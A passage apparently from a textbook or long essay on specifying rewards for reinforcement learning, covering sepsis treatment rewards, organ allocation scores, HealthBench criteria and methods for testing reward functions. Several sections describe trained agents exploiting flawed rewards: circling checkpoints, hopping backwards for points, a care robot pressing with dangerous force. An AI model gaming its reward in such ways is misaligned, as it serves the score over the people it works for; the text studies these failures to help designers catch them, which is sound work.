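Both additions treat the grades as measurements. The formula counts each step between grades as 1, whether it separates one kind of death from another (1 to 2), death from survival with severe damage (2 to 3), or a partial recovery from a good one (4 to 5). If the researchers had numbered the grades 0, 5, 60, 85 and 100, the order would be the same, but the step from death to survival would count for 55 and the step from a partial to a good recovery for 15.

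The choice between treatments A and B shows the effect. Suppose that total rewards end up proportional to the grades, and that deaths get grade 2, new dialysis patients grade 3 and other survivors grade 5. A then averages 4.30 and B averages 3.93, so A is preferred. On the scale where death is −100 and a good recovery is +100, grade 3 is worth −33, so a patient who leaves hospital on dialysis counts as closer to dead than to recovered. Many people on dialysis would object to that. No one involved in the study chose the figure, which follows from numbering the grades 1 to 5.

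To keep the numbers stable, the researchers later change the magnitudes again by squeezing each step's reward into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh, which compresses large values more than small ones. They say this preserves the relative order, which is true for single steps but not always for totals. Suppose one stay has step rewards of 3 and 0, and another has 1.4 and 1.4. If the scaling constant is 1, squeezing changes the totals from 3 and 2.8 to about 1.0 and 1.8, which reverses their order.

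These problems don't make the method worse than ±100, which also assigns magnitudes and leaves out every difference among survivors. But a hospital could improve the method at little expense by using a standard gamble or a time trade-off to ask patients and clinicians how far apart the five grades are, then putting the answers into the formula in place of 1 to 5.

### What the learned reward favoured

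Tan and colleagues kept the 25,370 of 30,594 hospital stays that had enough usable data, and 3,877 of those ended in death. They trained on 80% of the stays they kept and tested on the rest, where the learned reward rose with the grade (correlation 0.63). When they shuffled the grades among patients as a check, the rewards had almost no relation to the outcomes.

They also compared each reward's totals with what happened to the patients. A correlation further from 0 means a closer relation:

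| Outcome | Reward from discharge summaries | Survival only | SOFA, lactate and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| Days without organ support in the first week | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Time until shock ended | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| How independent the patient was on discharge | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The new reward is more closely related to every measure of recovery than the other two rewards are. Tan and colleagues say that it had stronger associations with outcomes including mortality, but the table shows a weaker one for death. This isn't surprising, since the other two rewards include survival directly. A designer who adopts the new reward gets a better signal about recovery but a slightly weaker one about death, and should state this tradeoff.

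The learned reward also penalised high doses for patients with little organ failure, and scored moderate doses higher than minimal ones for the sickest patients. This pattern looks medically sensible.

### Judging a policy from old records

To find out whether the policies would help, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if doctors had given different doses. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to past patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. If doctors gave a high dose to 20% of similar patients and the policy would give it to 80%, each patient who received it counts as 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 patients.

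The weights multiply over time. After ten such steps, one patient counts about a million times as much as before, so a few unusual stays can determine the result. Xu and colleagues used a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds no evidence about treatments that few patients received. Zhao therefore wants researchers to use at least two methods and report how many patients the estimate is effectively based on.

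Tan and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it needs a single reward to score every policy, and they were comparing different rewards. They measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the distance was greater. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several signs of severity at the start. For each standard deviation of extra distance, the results were:

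| Outcome | Policy from discharge summaries | Policy from survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death | 62% higher | 65% higher |
| Days without organ support in the first week | 0.84 fewer | 0.62 fewer |
| Time until shock ended | 7.8 hours longer | 5.1 hours longer |
| Average fluid per step | 61 ml more | 18 ml more |

The two policies performed about equally well on mortality, and the new one was more strongly associated with recovery. The pattern held in 4,404 patients from an Amsterdam hospital, which supports the method.

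But agreement with a policy can be associated with good results even when the policy is useless. For example, a policy might always recommend giving no vasopressors. Mildly ill patients usually receive none, so their doctors agree with the policy, and nearly all of them survive. Severely ill patients receive large doses, so their doctors disagree with it, and many of these patients die. Adjusting for initial severity removes only part of this effect, because a patient who gets worse on the second day will need more drugs and is also more likely to die.

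Two of the outcome measures make the problem worse. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient receives no vasopressors, and shock ends only after twelve hours without them. The new policy recommends little treatment for patients with less organ failure. When doctors gave more vasopressors than it recommended, these two measures got worse by definition, whether or not the drugs helped.

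The results for the study's random policy, which picks doses with no medical knowledge, support the same conclusion. For each standard deviation further their treatment was from this policy, patients came out of shock about 4 hours sooner and had 0.21 more days without organ support. Avoiding random doses may have helped them, but the way the study measures distance could also explain the result. With five dose levels, a patient who receives none of a drug is on average 2 levels away from a random dose, while one who receives the middle dose is 1.2 levels away. Patients who needed no drugs would therefore look furthest from the random policy and also recover fastest.

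Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't establish cause. In Zhao's terms, both their study and medR are on the lower rungs of an *evidence ladder*, and neither program has yet advised a doctor treating a patient. The ladder's six rungs are describing the problem in a medically meaningful way, checking what the records can reveal, estimating the policy's value, looking for ways it could fail, testing it with patients and staff, and monitoring it in use. A high score estimated from old records belongs to the third rung. The score is also calculated as if doctors would follow every recommendation, although in practice they would accept some, change others and ignore the rest.

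## Whose preferences the system follows

A sepsis program that scores every survivor +100 applies one set of values to every patient. Patients will give different answers if asked for better numbers, and other people also have something at stake, so asking patients won't settle whose preferences the program should follow. The patient cares about survival and life afterwards. The clinician has a workload and may have to defend the decision, the hospital needs free beds, and the payer worries about cost. A coffee robot affects the customer who ordered, the passer-by who has to step aside, and the building owner who pays for repairs to the lift.

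The preferences of everyone a system affects shouldn't all be combined into a single score. A passer-by gains nothing from a robot's coffee delivery and never agreed to the risk, so a fixed limit on collisions protects them better than a penalty that enough deliveries could outweigh. Whoever pays for care has a reasonable say in which treatments a hospital offers, but a much weaker one in a particular patient's dose. A system can also favor someone's interests without anyone choosing that, as hospital software favored the payer's when it predicted costs instead of health needs. Similarly, a robot that collects ratings through its app favors customers, because only they have the app.

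### Votes, averages and the worst-off

Suppose the robot can take a quiet route or a noisy one. The noisy route saves each of nine customers one minute, but it passes the desk of an employee for whom the noise is as bad as a 15-minute wait.

- A vote picks the noisy route, nine to one.
- An average picks the quiet route, because the noise does 15 minutes' worth of harm and saves only 9.
- A rule that puts the worst-off person first also picks the quiet route.

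If the noise were only as bad as a 5-minute wait, averaging would favor the noisy route instead. The vote would be nine to one in both cases, because a ranking doesn't show whether one person's loss outweighs the others' gains.

Majority voting can also produce a cycle. Suppose Sam ranks cappuccino first, then black coffee, then tea. A second employee ranks black coffee first, then tea, then cappuccino, and a third ranks tea first, then cappuccino, then black coffee. Two of the three prefer cappuccino to black coffee, two prefer black coffee to tea, and two prefer tea to cappuccino.

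Measuring each person's utilities doesn't fully settle whose preferences the system should follow. Suppose Sam and a colleague, Alex, share one pot of either coffee or tea. Sam's utilities are 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and Alex's are the reverse, so the totals tie. Alex's numbers would describe the same preferences if they were multiplied by 3, but tea would then win 3 to 1. Both versions fit any choice Alex makes alone, so those choices can't show which version is right.

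The designer therefore has to pick a common unit, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one. Counting minutes assumes that a minute matters equally to everyone, including someone who is late for a meeting. Using quality-adjusted life years assumes the same about a year of full health. Rescaling everyone's preferences to run from 0 to 1 gives a mild preference for coffee the same weight as an allergy to it. The worst-off rule needs less information, since it only has to identify who is worse off, but that still requires comparing people.

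### How people think a machine should divide benefits

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to choose one drink for two hotel guests. Each guest had given every drink a number for how much they would enjoy it. One of the tables came to this:

| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
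| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Smallest gap between guests |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | Best result for the worst-off guest |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | Highest total |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | Highest enjoyment for any one guest |

About 35 American online workers took part in each version of the task, and each made 20 such choices. In some versions they chose as the hotel manager, and in others they said what a robot manager should serve to friends, strangers or guests whose relationship they didn't know.

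The worst-off rule matched their choices best in every version. Gates and colleagues measured how much more closely people's choices followed each rule than random choices would. For the robot manager, the scores were 16.7 for the worst-off rule, 10.7 for the highest total and 8.6 for the smallest gap. The order was the same for a human manager, so people didn't seem to want a different kind of fairness from a machine than from a person.

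The answers changed when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which one. A single model fitted to everyone's choices then put 0.52 of the weight on the worst-off guest and 0.48 on the total. In the other versions, the same kind of model put all the weight on the worst-off guest. People may be more willing to risk a bad drink themselves for the chance of a very good one than to impose that risk on a stranger.

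In later experiments, participants served several drinks to the same guests and mostly favored whichever guest was worse off over the whole series. Suppose a robot serves Sam and Alex the same drink each day. Cappuccino is worth 8 to Sam and 2 to Alex, tea is worth 2 to Sam and 8 to Alex, and black coffee is worth 4 to each. If the robot applies the worst-off rule to each day separately, it always serves black coffee, which gives each of them 8 over two days. Alternating cappuccino and tea gives each of them 10, but the robot can alternate only if its state includes what it served yesterday.

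I would be cautious about applying the result to a hospital. Every drink had some value to both guests, neither guest had a greater need, and the two values never added up to more than 16. The other guest therefore lost at most a few points under the worst-off rule. A system that applied the rule strictly would choose 5 points for each of two patients over 4 for one and 100 for the other, and few people would defend that. The task also gave everyone's enjoyment on a common scale, which designers usually don't have.

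### A separate setting for each patient

A system doesn't need to combine people's preferences when each person can have a different result. For example, the antipsychotic drugs that reduce schizophrenia symptoms most tend to have worse side effects, and patients differ in how much they mind them. Lizotte and colleagues point out that doctors, patients and families weigh these outcomes by preferences that researchers don't know when they analyse the data.

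Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, respond by solving the problem for every possible set of weights at once. Their decision aid for schizophrenia covers symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. With just the first two, the reward is

(1 − δ) × symptom score + δ × weight score

where δ runs from 0, for a patient who cares only about symptoms, to 1, for a patient who cares only about weight. Suppose three drugs have these scores, with higher numbers better:

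| Drug | Symptoms | Weight | Value at δ = 0.1 | Value at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 75 | 55 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 67.5 | 57.5 |

Each drug's value is linear in δ. The lines for A and B cross at δ = 0.27, so A is best below that figure and B is best above it. The doctor only needs to know whether the patient's weight δ is above or below 0.27.

Treatment usually involves a series of decisions, and a patient who dislikes weight gain may switch drugs at the next appointment. The algorithm therefore starts with the last decision and works backwards:

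value of drug a now, at δ = average of (the value of the best next drug, at the same δ)

The average covers the ways patients' conditions may change after taking drug a. Since the best next drug depends on δ, the result is a line with bends, and the algorithm keeps track of the bends. With three outcomes, the possible weights form a triangle, and the algorithm divides it into regions that each have one best drug.

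Lizotte and colleagues' poster *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis* turns such a range into advice a patient could use. In its example, treatment 9 suits someone who would give up at most 7 points of symptom reduction for 1 point of better functioning. This trade-off corresponds to a weight of 7/8 on functioning, but most patients would probably find it easier to judge when it is stated in points.

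The method can also identify treatments that are never best, whatever the weights. Drug C is one of these, although neither A nor B beats it on both scores. A designer should hesitate before deleting C, because a patient who wants a symptom score of at least 70, and then as little weight gain as possible, would choose it. A weighted sum can't express that preference because the preference includes a minimum score.

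### Keeping the settings usable

A program can offer different settings only if its predictions stay accurate under all of them. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can fail. Simple models of how patients respond to treatment are easier for doctors to inspect, but they can't predict everything well. If the reward concerns only low blood pressure, training such a model to produce good decisions will make it predict blood pressure well at the expense of other outcomes. Similarly, a cancer model built for a hospital that prioritizes the drug's effect on the disease might give poor advice in palliative care, where side effects matter more.

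Their remedy is to train the model for a range of weights. Doctors supply only the ends of the range, and training selects a model whose decisions score well on average across the range and above a set level under the original weights. In tests on simulators, including one for cancer, and on hospital data about low blood pressure, these models made better decisions under new weights than the standard alternatives. But because the method optimises the average, patients with unusual priorities could still get worse advice than others.

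Robots can adjust to people too, though an office robot may meet each visitor only once or twice. In *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick let the robot ask questions during the job and penalize it for the annoyance. A tour guide, for example, asks whether a visitor likes the outdoors before choosing between a park and a museum. The software plans a branch for each answer and adds up the results over all user types, weighting them equally.

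That last assumption can make the robot ask too often. Suppose some visitors want their cup at the desk and others would rather collect it, and asking costs 1 point:

| Plan | Visitor who wants desk delivery | Visitor who would rather collect |
|---|---|---|
| Always deliver to the desk | 10 | 5 |
| Always leave at the collection point | 4 | 8 |
| Ask first | 9 | 7 |

If both types of visitor count equally, asking is the best option, with a total of 16 compared with 15 and 12 for the other two. If 95% of visitors want desk delivery, asking averages 8.9 and always delivering to the desk averages 9.75. Weighting the types by how common they are would therefore be more efficient, but the robot would never ask the minority what they want.

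### Public weights for donor lungs

A system that allocates scarce organs can't use each patient's individual settings. A patient who put a high weight on their own survival would move up the list, so everyone has to accept the same weights.

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs. It chose lungs as the first organ for a system that replaces hard boundaries between groups of patients with a single score (OPTN, 2021). This score, called the Composite Allocation Score, took effect in March 2023. To choose the weights, OPTN ran several rounds of an analysis that infers priorities from people's choices. Its lung committee then asked for simulations of how different weights on urgency, survival after transplant and travel would affect patients.

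The weights changed on 7 May 2026, as OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out:

| Part of the score | Points before | Points now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over a year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes a match harder (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
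| Patient access: under 18 at registration | 20 | 18.89 |
| Patient access: past living organ donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

The weights are only part of the specification, because each row also needs a scale. The urgency points follow a curve:

points = maximum × (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

where "days" is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Under the old maximum of 25, a patient with half a year got about 4 points and one with a fifth of a year got about 13. The curve therefore builds in some priority for the worst-off. The points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line.

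The scale for distance changed along with its weight, and that change was much larger than the move from 10 to 15 suggests. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles, a patient used to lose about 1.3 points. Now the loss is 9. Consider two adults who differ only in urgency and distance:

| Patient | Urgency + distance, old score | Urgency + distance, new score |
|---|---|---|
| 73 expected days, 1,000 nautical miles away | 12.6 + 7.2 = 19.8 | 11.9 + 3.8 = 15.7 |
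| Half a year expected, 400 nautical miles away | 4.2 + 8.4 = 12.6 | 3.9 + 12.8 = 16.7 |

The more urgent patient was ahead by about 7 points and is now behind by 1. As with swing weights, the range matters as much as the weight.

The adjustment doesn't change how two patients at the same hospital rank relative to each other, because all their other points shrink by the same proportion. It disadvantages patients who need lungs from far away.

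### The argument over the lung score

OPTN's reason for the change was that organ procurement organisations, which offer donated organs to hospitals, were increasingly skipping the official order. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the rise to the 2023 score, under which lungs travelled further and more hospitals appeared near the top of each list. An HRSA representative said about 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. If people ignore the list, the weights no longer describe who gets an organ, so it was reasonable to ask whether people would follow a simpler list more often.

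The lung committee cast 12 votes on 17 November 2025 for leaving the score alone while monitoring the trend (OPTN, 2025). When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine members picked the 15% version and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted that version as an emergency action.

The committee had seen simulations of the 15% version. In them, travel fell by about 100 nautical miles, and the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error. Children and short patients, who already have more trouble finding a match, might get slightly fewer transplants. A representative of the group that analyses transplant data added that such disadvantages compound. Short patients are more often women, and a short woman with blood type O is at a disadvantage because of both her height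 and her blood type.

Members also doubted that distance was the main cause of the problem. Hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient, so working through 20 patients could take 11 hours even if every hospital were nearby. Out-of-sequence offers had also begun to fall before anyone changed the score.

Public commenters on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* differed on which patients should bear the burden of giving distance more points. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme argued that the change would hurt older patients with scarred lungs, whom the five-year survival points already put at a disadvantage. They noted that hospitals unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers. Neeraj Sinha wanted the old weights back, but proposed that if distance kept its 15 points, the extra 5 should come entirely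 from the points for children. Even cutting every other row in proportion takes points from blood type O patients, whose share OPTN had raised in September 2023 after their transplant rate fell.

The Lung Transplant Foundation (a patient group) and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected to the lack of evidence and to the use of the emergency procedure. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, reports more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths under the 2023 score, which supports those who wanted to keep the score unchanged. HRSA replies that the score may not have caused the improvement.

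The new weights are in force, according to OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. They expire after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them. OPTN took public comments from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026). In August the Board discussed a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, according to its agenda. That policy addresses those offers directly, without taking points from any patient.

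Publishing the weights let patients and doctors see which points had moved and calculate who would lose, though it didn't produce agreement. When a reward function is hidden, the people it disadvantages can't do this.

### Five years of benefit from a liver

A time limit can act as a hidden weight, as it did in the British liver score. The scheme that began in 2018 ranked patients by *transplant benefit*, their predicted survival over the next five years with a transplant minus their predicted survival without one. This measure leaves out any survival gained after five years, although it seems fair to all ages because it counts only the time a transplant adds.

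Suppose the predictions for two patients are:

| Patient | Years alive in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Five-year benefit | Benefit over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 24 years |
| Aged 62 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 12 years |

The score ranks the older patient first, although the younger one would gain twice as many years. It counts only survival within five years, and a younger patient who is likely to survive most of that period anyway has little to gain within it. Researchers modelled the British score and reported in a *Lancet* journal that it gave younger patients lower priority than older ones with similarly severe liver disease.

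A longer window would help the younger patient, but predictions twenty years ahead are much less reliable. Counting whole lifetimes could also leave older patients with almost no chance of a liver. The choice of window therefore needs the same public discussion as the weights.

### Points for medical chatbots

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how language models answer medical questions, scores answers against criteria written by physicians. Each criterion carries positive points for something the answer should include or negative points for something it should avoid. An answer's score is its total points divided by the highest total it could have earned.

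These points are weights, with the same weakness as any weighted sum. Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the criteria are:

- tells the person to call an ambulance: +10
- explains the warning signs: +6
- uses plain language: +4
- suggests waiting until morning: −8

An answer that only says to call an ambulance scores 10 out of 20, the same as one that clearly explains the warning signs but never mentions an ambulance. Most doctors would consider the second answer far worse. A developer who trained a model on these points would need to give the ambulance advice more weight, or fail any answer that omits it.

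Physicians can judge well whether an answer is accurate or dangerous. They have less authority over a choice between longer life and fewer side effects when both options are medically sound. If the criteria reward recommending the treatment with the best survival rate, the model will learn to apply the physicians' priorities to every patient. The criteria can instead reward asking what the patient cares about, or explaining which priorities would favour each treatment, as the schizophrenia decision aid does.

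## Testing a specification before and after deployment

Even when everyone agrees whose preferences a system should follow, the designer can write them down incorrectly. A reviewer can catch many of these mistakes with simple arithmetic before anyone trains a policy. Starting there makes sense because later tests take more time and equipment.

### Does the reward rank the clear cases correctly?

The reviewer imagines two trajectories, one of which everyone would agree is better, and adds up the reward for each. For the coffee robot, one could be staying in its charging bay all morning, and the other knocking someone over halfway to Sam's desk. If the collision scores higher, the reward function is wrong.

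Published reward functions often fail this test. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers about programs that learn to drive and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward of a car that stays parked and of one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

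It is easy to set a crash penalty too low. If a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 20 points for crashing, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 30 points (50 minus 20), while a parked car scores 0.

The same test can catch simple mistakes. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), non-experts wrote reward functions for a simulated robot that had to approach a cabinet. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the robot for moving away. Comparing a trajectory that approaches the cabinet with one that retreats from it would probably have exposed the error.

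### How many crashes does the reward allow?

A reward function can rank a crash below staying parked and still allow far too many crashes. A reviewer can find out how many by calculating the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average score. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −50. Five successful drives then offset one crash, so the break-even rate is one crash every 5 × 10 + 5 = 55 kilometres. Driving scores higher on average than staying parked for any car that crashes less often than once every 55 kilometres.

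Knox and colleagues calculated this figure for the nine reward functions and compared it with American accident statistics. Even the strictest function would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small. A program that has just started learning crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move, like the coffee robot that stays in its bay. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the realistic penalty in the true reward function, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

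They list six more checks, which might turn up problems like these in the coffee robot:

| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a method instead of a result | The robot earns points for using the back corridor |
| Loopholes | The robot circles a checkpoint to collect the same progress points again |
| Missing outcomes | The reward has no term for noise, so a noisy route scores as well as a quiet one |
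| Duplicate terms | A collision penalty and a repair bill both charge for the same dent |
| Tuning by trial and error | The designer adjusts the spill penalty until the trained robot looks right |
| Incomplete description | Nobody recorded how long a time step lasts or when a delivery ends |

The first two identify definite faults, and the other four are warnings. The most common fault was rewarding a method, which at least 13 of the 19 papers did. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

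### Why tuning by trial and error misleads

Most designers write a reward function, train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the reward's numbers and repeat. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards worked this way.

A trained robot's behaviour depends on the reward, the learning algorithm and the length of training. If the algorithm learns slowly, the designer may add points to the reward to speed up learning. Those points can have untested effects when someone later trains the robot for longer or changes the algorithm. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning temporary training hints, if they are separate from the true reward, and for correcting the reward when the designer watches the robot and realises that people want something different.

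Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured the problem on a small simulated task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The designer sets a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

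The researchers trained agents with 5,196 combinations of these four numbers and ranked the combinations by true score. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12. Changing the discount factor would be expected to change the ranking somewhat, because it also changes which policy is best. But the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, doesn't affect which policy is best, and agreement was still only 0.11 when it was changed.

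Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The best policy under the submitted reward did the task properly in 83% of cases when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

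The main cause of the faulty rewards was that people graded how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds the grades up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. These look like sensible grades. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. Roughly, it earns:

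- on the way to the food, only hungry: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- eating until it gets thirsty: 10 × 1 = 10
- on the way back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1) = −9

That makes a reward of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.18 a step, even if it is thirsty one step in eleven. If it left for the food, it would also get thirsty before arriving on about six trips in ten. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to keep drinking forever and never eat.

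This is only one small task, and everyone knew its true score in advance. Sepsis treatment has no agreed score to check against, so the same mistake would be harder to notice. A reviewer can at least ask the designer to train with more than one algorithm, test the hardest layout as well as the easiest, and keep every version of the reward they tried.

### When a language model does the tuning

Language models that write reward functions can also revise their own code after feedback on how the trained robot behaved. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on 21 simulated tasks. It also tested 30 design choices, such as how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and only four clearly helped.

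The revisions didn't bring the rewards closer to those supplied with the tasks. In 40 combinations of method and tabletop task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because some of the supplied rewards have loopholes of their own. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that earned about as much by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place.

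A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. Two of the researchers rated whether the robot had completed its task, and their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the tabletop tasks but only 0.36 on the care tasks. These figures are rough because there were no other raters. Still, anyone reviewing a robot that touches people should check the recorded forces as well as the video.

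### Comparing the reward's order with a person's

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking of clear cases into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reviewer calculates which of each pair has the higher total reward. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

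where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for a reversed order. It requires no training and no "correct" reward function for comparison. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it.

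Their example uses the car that scores 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks the four options as success, gamble, parked, crash. Most people would rank staying parked above the gamble, which reverses one of the six pairs. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

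Eleven practitioners then used the coefficient on Hungry-Thirsty. In each round they saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and had to pick the better of two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficients. However, the ranking came from the task's true score instead of an expert, and the study didn't count the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

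Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% otherwise. With six people in one group and five in the other, both figures are very uncertain. The coefficient saved little work, since people who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

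The researchers therefore developed a version that software can maximise directly to learn the reward. A designer who uses it needs new comparisons to test the reward, because the reward will already fit the ones used to learn it.

The number of comparisons also matters. In Hungry-Thirsty, 12 trajectories (66 pairs) gave nearly the same results as 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used the coefficient to screen rewards for a racing game, found it reliable only above a certain number of recorded preferences. Its design runs collected only ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the screening probably helped little.

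### What agreement between rankings can't detect

If the designer of the car raises the crash penalty from 50 to 100, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, just below staying parked, and the coefficient rises to a perfect 1. Yet the reward still allows one crash for every ten successful drives. A penalty of a million would also score 1, because a perfect score shows only that the penalty is above 90, the point at which the gamble and staying parked are equal.

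Without the gamble, the test would show even less, because any negative score for a crash correctly ranks success above staying parked and staying parked above crashing. To check whether the reward limits crashes to one in a million drives, the list must include a gamble with roughly those odds, and people find such small probabilities hard to judge. Calculating kilometres per collision is a better test here because it gives the magnitude directly.

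The coefficient also counts every reversal equally. Ranking a collision above a parked robot lowers the score as much as swapping two deliveries whose times differ by a second. A reviewer should therefore read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score. Most of the 11 practitioners in the first study liked having both, and 73% preferred the version with a chart of the two rankings.

### Searching for situations that expose a bad reward

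*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses software to propose test cases, instead of relying on the reviewer to think of them. The method builds on inverse reward design. It keeps a large set of possible true rewards that fit what the designer has written so far, and looks for a new situation in which the designer's next revision would rule out as many of them as possible.

Suppose two rewards are still equally likely for the coffee robot. Under the first, passing 20 centimetres from a person is fine, and under the second it is bad. In an empty corridor both produce the same route, so a test there can't show which is right. In a narrow corridor with someone standing in it, the robot squeezes past under the first reward and waits under the second. The designer's reaction can then settle which reward is right, a gain of one *bit* of information. The software estimates this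 gain for many situations and shows the designer the situation with the highest estimate.

He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. They revised each reward over four rounds, using new situations that were generated by the software, drawn at random or taken from a list of the most crowded roads. Rewards revised with the software's situations led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in situations held back for testing.

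The crowded roads were less useful than one might expect, because they tended to resemble one another and earlier revisions had often dealt with the problems they posed. In one of the software's examples, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In others, it narrowly missed another vehicle, which experts disliked but which would have passed a test that only counted collisions.

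The method needs a simulator that can produce realistic situations, and it can't generate any that the simulator leaves out. It is also slow because it must plan a route for every possible reward in every candidate situation. He and Dragan don't guarantee that it will find the worst cases. For a drinks robot, a designer could get some of the benefit by asking cleaners, visitors and wheelchair users to suggest awkward situations.

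### Where does the recommended action change?

A reward that passes these tests still contains weights that nobody knows exactly. A *sensitivity analysis* shows which of them matter:

1. Give each weight a plausible range, based on how much people's answers varied.
2. Move one weight through its range and note each value at which the best action changes.
3. Do the same for the probabilities.
4. Try combinations of extreme values, since two harmless changes can matter together.
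5. Report the switching points beside the current values, in units people understand.

Take the coffee robot's three driving styles, and let s be the number of minutes of waiting that are as bad as a spill:

| Style | Minutes | Chance of a spill | Cost in minutes | Best when s is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 3 | 40% | 3 + 0.4s | Below 10 |
| Normal | 5 | 20% | 5 + 0.2s | Between 10 and 15 |
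| Very slow | 8 | 0% | 8 | Above 15 |

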